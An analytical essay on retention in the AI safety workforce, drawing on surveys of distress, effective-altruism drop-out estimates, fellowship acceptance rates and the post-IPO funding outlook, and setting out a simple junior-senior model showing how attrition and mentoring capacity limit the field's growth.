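Kelly-Bene concluded that ordinary working conditions could cause much of the distress. He added that people in AI safety should be a little suspicious of the idea that they are suffering from the importance of their work, because it's flattering. Someone replied that AI safety is well funded and lacks the poor pay and job insecurity of academia, so similar rates of distress would point to an extra burden from the subject. Kelly-Bene answered that many people in the field are on fellowships and short grants, while postdocs tend to get funding for years rather than months.

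We can't settle this argument with these numbers, because hardly any two in the same row measure the same thing. Worrying about work is much more common than having clinically significant anxiety, so the gap between 54% and 17% doesn't mean that AI safety is three times as stressful. Even among academics, the postdoc survey put symptoms of anxiety disorders at 39%, more than double the figure for PhD students, so a ten-point gap between academics and AI safety workers is very weak evidence that the two groups differ.

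A comparison within the field would be more useful. Greenberg could repeat his survey and ask about cause area, contract length and how often people meet their manager. If researchers with permanent jobs were doing much better than those on short grants, job insecurity would be the more likely cause, though the permanent staff might also be older and more confident. If both groups were doing equally badly, and worse than software engineers with similar hours, the stakes of the work would seem more important. People in many demanding jobs would recognise the top complaints, so for now it seems reasonable for employers to fix these ordinary problems first.

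### Mid-career entrants

People who enter AI safety after 10 or 20 years in another profession often have more to lose. They may have a mortgage, children, a partner with a job in another city and a reputation that counts for little in the new field. According to the August essay, they also know what a well-run newsroom, law firm or security team is like. Vague instructions and a social life spent entirely with colleagues may seem normal to someone who joined AI safety at 19, but a former civil servant may think the organisation amateurish and leave.

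Of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, seven felt they could no longer sustain their efforts to enter the field. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had won a career-change grant or a paid fellowship, and five had started building something of their own instead of waiting to be hired. One described the field as full of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

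Part of the strain comes from applying for jobs. In the article's illustration, 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, a total of 2,000 hours, of which only four lead to a job. Seven interviewees wanted more useful feedback, since rejected applicants often can't tell whether the problem was skill, timing or an unfamiliar CV. People who give up at this stage don't appear in any employer's attrition rate, because nobody employed them. The essay's advice to career-change programmes is to make sure they lead to a real job that uses what the person already knows.

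### How many people drop out of the wider community

Joey Savoie made an early estimate of departures from effective altruism by looking at 38 people he knew in the movement. According to *Empirical data on value drift*, about half had become less committed within five years, often after starting work, moving city, marrying or having children. Most of those he asked had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

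Many of them had only cut back. Savoie sorted people by commitment, using donations of roughly 50% or 10% of income as a guide. Seven of the 16 people in the 50% group fell below that level, but about five moved to the 10% level and only about two dropped out completely. The group's drop-out rate is therefore 44% if cutting back counts as dropping out, or about 12% if it doesn't.

Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, used a stricter definition, counting people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers high-impact. The most informative of his six datasets was an attendance list from a 2014 retreat, which, unlike a survey of current members, includes people who later left. By 2020, ten of the 69 people on the list (14%) had dropped out. Only one of the 24 speakers had, compared with about 20% of the others.

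At the other extreme, about 1,500 people answered the community's survey in 2014, but only 885 of the 2018 respondents said they had joined by 2014. That suggests a loss of 40% in four years. But some of the missing people had probably only stopped filling in surveys, and the survey reached many who had never been very involved.

Todd combined all this into rough estimates for four groups, counting people who become less involved as well as those who leave. The last column converts each estimate into a constant yearly rate.

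| Group | Less involved or gone after five years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with close social ties to the community | 10% | 2.1% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged people | 20% | 4.4% |
| Enthusiastic, but without many social ties | 30% | 6.9% |
| Signed a pledge to give away part of their income, but otherwise not very involved | 40% | 9.7% |

Todd expected the true yearly rates to be higher at first and lower later. A check in 2021 gave a result close to his second estimate. Conference organisers ran an automatic search of the records of the community's websites, events and surveys for the 129 people who had said in 2020 that they worked for an effective altruism organisation. The search found 70% of them, which looked like a loss of 30% in about a year. When the organisers looked up the missing people by hand, only six of the 129 (4.7%) seemed to have left.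 An AI safety programme that tracked its alumni by whether they still opened its emails could be wrong by just as much.

*Retention in EA* compares Todd's 20% with other groups' drop-out rates over five years. These were 54% among highly involved members of Southern Baptist youth ministries, 14–26% among vegetarians and 15–51% among people who had signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. The groups differ in age and in what counts as leaving, so the comparison shows only that 20% isn't alarming for a movement that asks a lot of people.

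All these figures are now dated. Todd warned in 2020 that the movement hadn't yet been through a major scandal. Two years later FTX collapsed, and its founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. AI safety has also hired many people who never belonged to the movement. In the 2024 community survey, 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but that figure excludes people who had already left.

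Todd thought social ties were probably the most important influence on who stays, and Qiu and colleagues found a similar link in open source. The same ties can make it hard to rest, as the Constellation resident discovered. A fellowship can introduce its fellows to one another without housing them together, and someone with friends outside the field has people to turn to when work is going badly.

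### Leaving a job without leaving the field

Staff turnover at an organisation can be high even when few people are leaving AI safety. If a company employs 20 safety researchers and five leave in a year, its attrition rate is 25%. But if three of them join other safety organisations, one starts a PhD in alignment and one goes to make video games, the field has lost one person in 20, or 5%. People can also leave the field without changing employer, for example when a safety researcher moves to a team that makes the same company's models more capable.

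Public resignations are therefore poor evidence about retention. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. But according to his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. So his resignation didn't shrink the AI safety field, and he might yet join it. A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged the people at those companies who care most about safety to leave. Anyone who took his advice and joined a nonprofit would raise a company's attrition rate without changing the size of the field.

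The community estimates don't show how many people leave AI safety either, because Todd would still count someone who moved from AI safety to animal welfare as involved. Measuring that would require a study that follows named people from job to job.

### Paying to keep people

Julian Hazell argues that if funders will pay a lot to bring new people into AI safety, they should also pay to help the people already there. He asked an AI model to estimate how much of the field's output is lost to mental health problems, and got 6–7%, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%. The estimate is very rough, and Hazell says he only skimmed the reasoning behind it. But even a small loss could be expensive. In a field of 3,000 people, one percentage point of output is a year's work by 30 people, or $6 million at an assumed $200,000 each.

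The case depends on finding something that works. One objection is that believing the stakes are high makes people both anxious and hard-working, so relieving the anxiety might not recover all the lost output. Another is that people don't use the help that already exists. A coach who had worked with the effective altruism community for nearly five years reported only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences, although one directory lists 80 coaches and therapists. Some people may not know about the directory, and others can't discuss confidential work with an outsider.

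Respondents to Greenberg's survey who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say they helped. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, says its programme could add four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large effect, but the figure comes from the provider, and participants had chosen to seek help.

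Longer grants would deal with insecurity directly, and a funder could test them. It could take 100 successful applicants, fund a random half of them for two years and the rest for one, and survey everyone after ten months, before the shorter grants run out. With 50 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a fall from 45% to about 20% in the share thinking of cutting back or leaving. The funder could also look everyone up three years later to see how many had left.

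## Whether retention is what limits the field's growth

Paying to keep people makes AI safety grow faster only if departures limit its growth. The field could instead be short of supervisors for newcomers, jobs or money. These shortages are hard to separate, because a job needs a salary and usually a supervisor, and some of the missing supervisors are people who left. One way to compare the shortages is to imagine ending one while everything else stays the same. For example, money isn't the limit if employers would still have nobody to manage new staff after donors doubled every budget.

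### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, mostly with founders, team leads and hiring managers. Plenty of talented juniors were entering the field, but technical organisations had too few senior people to train them. According to MATS Research, even organisations with money to hire had this problem, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops.

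Employers therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision from the start. They trusted having worked with a candidate, or a recommendation from a respected colleague, more than interviews or publications. This helps explain why applicants complain of too few jobs while employers complain of too few people. Both can be right if most vacancies require people who can work independently and most applicants can't yet.

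Some employers thought a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Several wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as judgement, speed and independence. Each of these ideas could keep employers from giving scarce supervision to the wrong people, though none would create more supervisors.

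A few larger organisations were limited by internal rules on headcount rather than by supervision. They could have trained more people but weren't allowed to hire them. In governance, employers more often said that candidates didn't understand how government works, which people mostly learn by working in it. That finding is less certain because Teichman did fewer governance interviews.

The interviews are also weak evidence about retention because they were about hiring. A manager whose experienced staff keep leaving may well describe the problem as a shortage of experienced staff. To find out whether departures contribute to the shortage, someone would have to ask each organisation how many senior people it had lost in the past two years and where they went.

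Part of the shortage may also come from employers' standards. Employers tend to want people who are both experienced and already familiar with AI safety, and few people are both. Some of the experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had been trying for months to enter the field. Many people who have run a software team or a policy office could manage juniors while a research lead chose the research questions. An organisation that split the job this way could supervise more people without waiting for its juniors to become senior.

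### What low acceptance rates show

Fellowships turn away most applicants. In mid-2026 MATS and ARENA each accepted about 5%, and SPAR expected to accept 10%. Many other research fellowships reportedly accept less than 3%.

These acceptance rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 50 places. Each fellowship accepts only 5% of its applicants, but together the ten have 500 places, enough for half of the people. Fellowships would have to compare their lists of applicants to find out how many people were rejected by every fellowship they applied to.

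An acceptance rate also doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants were good enough. Some fellowships leave places empty despite having many applicants, which suggests that their staff or mentors think the remaining applicants aren't good enough. If so, even a few more applicants would help, but only if they were stronger than those being rejected.

There was no sign in autumn 2026 that newcomers had become scarce, although fellowships don't seem to have published application totals for those months. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg described several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short research posts in AI safety. He had read so many mentors' projects that he turned the lists from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp into a dataset. He is only one applicant, but the field might lose people willing to do that kind of unpaid work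 before any employer can retain them.

### Money after Anthropic's listing

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving called work to reduce the risks of AI "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money. It was trying to attract other donors, which gave it a reason to stress the shortage, but it also saw more funding requests than almost anyone. Lack of money clearly limited some projects, including AI Safety Camp in 2024.

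The funding outlook changed in 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and nobody had committed to giving that amount. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

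Most of that money hasn't arrived, and much of it will go to other causes, such as global health. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. But even 1% of Berger's $40 billion would give AI safety $400 million a year, enough to employ 2,000 people at $200,000 each, which matches the low end of Kidd's estimate for the size of the whole field in 2026.

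Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide who gets AI safety grants, and doing this well takes much the same knowledge as supervising well. The president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Busy grantmakers may prefer a few large grants, like the $36 million that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. If an organisation uses such a grant to hire senior staff from another safety group, the field has no more supervisors than before. The field gains only if the money is used to recruit people from outside, train more juniors or keep someone who would have left.

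Much of the new money also depends on the price of AI companies' shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely those companies were to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the field's older donors are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit old and new funders at once. A funder who wants to offer researchers three-year contracts could set aside the full amount in cash upfront. Otherwise, the contracts could end just when other employers are cutting jobs.

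The end of the restrictions on Anthropic's shares could also affect retention directly. Senior safety researchers who become rich may stop working, or they may leave to start organisations or make grants, which would help with two shortages.

### Juniors, seniors and the supply of training

The simple workforce equation treats everyone in the field as alike, so it can't show how losing a supervisor differs from losing a beginner. A model with two groups can. Let J be the number of juniors and S the number of seniors. Each year a share j of juniors leave and a share p become seniors, while a share s of seniors leave. Each senior also trains m new juniors a year. Then

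next year's juniors = (1 − j − p)J + mS

next year's seniors = pJ + (1 − s)S

If p, j and s are all 20% and m is 1 (invented values), the field settles into a mix of about 64% juniors and 36% seniors and grows 15.8% a year. The table starts with 1,000 people in that mix and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Long-run yearly growth | People after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 2,080 |
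| Junior attrition falls to 10% | 20.0% | 2,550 |
| Senior attrition falls to 10% | 22.2% | 2,640 |
| Each senior trains 1.5 juniors a year | 25.7% | 3,360 |

Halving junior attrition keeps 64 more people in the field in the first year, compared with 36 for halving senior attrition. The field is the same size under either change after three years, and from then on it is larger if senior attrition is halved.

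With 20% annual attrition, a senior stays for five years on average and trains five juniors. Juniors are as likely to be promoted as to leave, so half of them become seniors, and each senior produces 2.5 future seniors. If junior attrition halves, two-thirds of juniors become seniors, and each senior produces 3.3. If senior attrition halves instead, each senior stays for ten years on average and produces five.

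The number of applicants doesn't appear in the equations, so doubling it adds nobody to the field as long as there are already enough suitable people to fill the m places each senior offers. A larger pool can help only indirectly, by letting programmes choose people who are more likely to stay or become good supervisors.

### What the result depends on

The case for concentrating on retaining seniors is much weaker if few of them leave. Todd estimates that 2% to 4% of the most engaged effective altruists leave each year, which suggests that senior attrition in AI safety could be closer to 5% than to 20%. At 5%, with the other values unchanged, the field grows by 25.5% a year. Halving senior attrition then adds only 1.7 percentage points, while halving junior attrition adds 3.4 and raising m from 1 to 1.5 adds 9.5.

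On those numbers, the supply of training limits growth much more than retention does. However, s has to include every senior who stops training people, even if they stay in the field. Someone who gives up mentoring to concentrate on their own research, or takes a job in which they manage nobody, counts the same as someone who retires. An organisation could lose a fifth of its supervisors each year even if almost nobody leaves.

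The model also assumes that a senior can train a certain number of new people each year, whatever happened to the previous ones. Perhaps a senior can instead look after only a certain number of juniors at a time. Call that number k. If there is always a queue of applicants, someone new takes the place of any junior who leaves, and

yearly growth = pk − s

The formula no longer includes junior attrition, so halving it has no effect on growth. With k set to 1.79, the ratio of juniors to seniors in the first model, growth is again 15.8%. Halving senior attrition raises growth to 25.8%.

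MATS Research's interviews are closer to this second version, since employers described a limit on how many people a senior can handle. But the second version goes too far in treating juniors as interchangeable. Someone in their second year needs less help than a beginner and is closer to promotion, so replacing them with a beginner takes up more of the senior's time and means waiting longer for the next supervisor. Junior retention therefore probably matters, but less than one would expect from the number of people who leave.

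Both versions assume that money and jobs grow as fast as the number of people ready for them. If budgets grow by only 10% a year, the field will grow by 10% even if its training system could support 20%, and the extra people it trains will have to leave. Slow growth would then cause higher attrition rather than result from it, and coaching or peer support would do little to reduce that attrition.

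### What AI research assistants could change

People MATS interviewed said senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices when an AI has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix, while a beginner often accepts code that somebody later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and to place more value on people who can choose good questions, make strategic decisions and direct AI systems.

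AI could therefore raise or lower m. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code and answers routine questions would free some of a senior's time, and a senior who now trains one newcomer a year might train 1.5. But a senior who can hand experiments to an AI agent has less reason to take on a newcomer. If m fell to 0.5 in the original example, growth would drop from 15.8% to about 3%, and at 0.4 the field would stop growing.

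The promotion rate could also fall if AI agents take over running experiments, because juniors learn which results to trust by running experiments that fail. A programme may then need to set exercises purely for training.

A field with fewer juniors could still produce more research if each senior directs many capable AI agents. Anyone who thinks the next two or three years will be decisive might accept having fewer juniors. Over ten years, though, the field would come to rely on seniors whom nobody is learning to replace, unless AI can do their work too. These forecasts are also uncertain. When a reader asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked, though the report's broad categories of researcher still seemed sound.

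### Some departures are good decisions

A short placement lets people find out whether they like research. Those who dislike it can leave and free a place for somebody else. A programme that persuaded everyone to stay would keep some people who would be happier and more useful elsewhere. This objection to retaining everyone is strongest for people who leave in the first weeks, before they have received much training. A junior who leaves after four weeks has used about a tenth as much supervision as one who leaves after 40.

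But the people who leave aren't reliably the ones least suited to the work. Among NIH grant applicants, a narrow rejection drove out scientists whose records were as good as those of the narrow winners. People also leave because their visa runs out, a grant ends or a manager neglects them, which have little to do with how good they are. A fellowship could check this by having mentors rate every fellow before anyone knows who will stay. If those who leave the field were rated as highly as those who stay, the programme is losing good people and shouldn't describe its attrition as sorting.

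Others leave one organisation to do more for the field elsewhere, as EleutherAI's founders did when they took paid jobs in alignment. A volunteer project should welcome these departures, as long as someone takes over their work.

The gain is less clear among senior people. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he left the funder after almost seven years. He had come to lead a team there studying how much is at stake with advanced AI, and he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. The funder lost an experienced person even though he stayed in the field.

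People disagree about whether a move to an AI company helps, partly because some think safety staff make these companies more careful, while others agree with Bengio that safety staff should leave them. Retention figures can't settle this disagreement, so a programme that reports its results could list alumni at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments separately and let readers judge.

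### More people doesn't always mean better research

Losing ten people who were repeating one another's work may do less harm than losing one who started a new line of research. If 10 out of 100 researchers produce half of the field's value, each of them produces as much as nine of the others. An attrition rate of 10% could then remove anywhere from about 6% to half of that value, depending on who leaves.

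Researchers disagree about who is most valuable to the field. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wished the typical safety researcher would take on more ambitious problems, and thought job and funding incentives discouraged it. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out in detail how a neural network computes its answers) had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. If he is right, high retention among those researchers increased the harm.

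The field has to decide whom to keep before people agree on this. It could track the overall departure rate and also departures among people whom colleagues with different views all rate highly. It could also help people change topic without leaving, since a researcher whose approach has failed still knows how to run experiments and supervise others. Braun's point about incentives also applies. Someone whose next grant depends on publishing within six months will either avoid risky questions or risk having to leave, and longer funding would help with both problems.

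### When safety training leads to work on capabilities

Fellowships teach people to run experiments on large models, which also helps them get jobs making AI more capable. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, only one of the 72 respondents worked on capabilities. MATS's longer-term career records show a much higher proportion, with about one person in capabilities for every eight in safety roles. People who had moved to capabilities were probably less likely to answer the survey.

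The usual defence of programmes that also send people into capabilities research is that safety has far fewer researchers, so each new one makes a larger difference. Suppose 3,000 people work on safety and 30,000 on capabilities. A programme that sends 80 people into safety and ten into capabilities increases the number of safety researchers by 2.7% and the number of capabilities researchers by 0.03%.

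This calculation assumes that the ratio between the two groups is what matters and that people in each group contribute about equally. One unusually good engineer could speed up capabilities more than the ten average people in the example, and faster progress would leave less time for safety research. Some safety work also makes models more useful, which can help companies sell them and pay for larger ones. But someone who learned about the dangers in a fellowship may be quicker to raise concerns inside a capabilities team, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

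The defence is probably good enough for a typical fellowship at eight to one, but it weakens as a programme focuses on general engineering skills and admits people with little interest in safety. A programme also has the best chance of changing those people's careers. A fellowship that wants to reach them should find out how many later work on capabilities and publish that number next to its retention rate.
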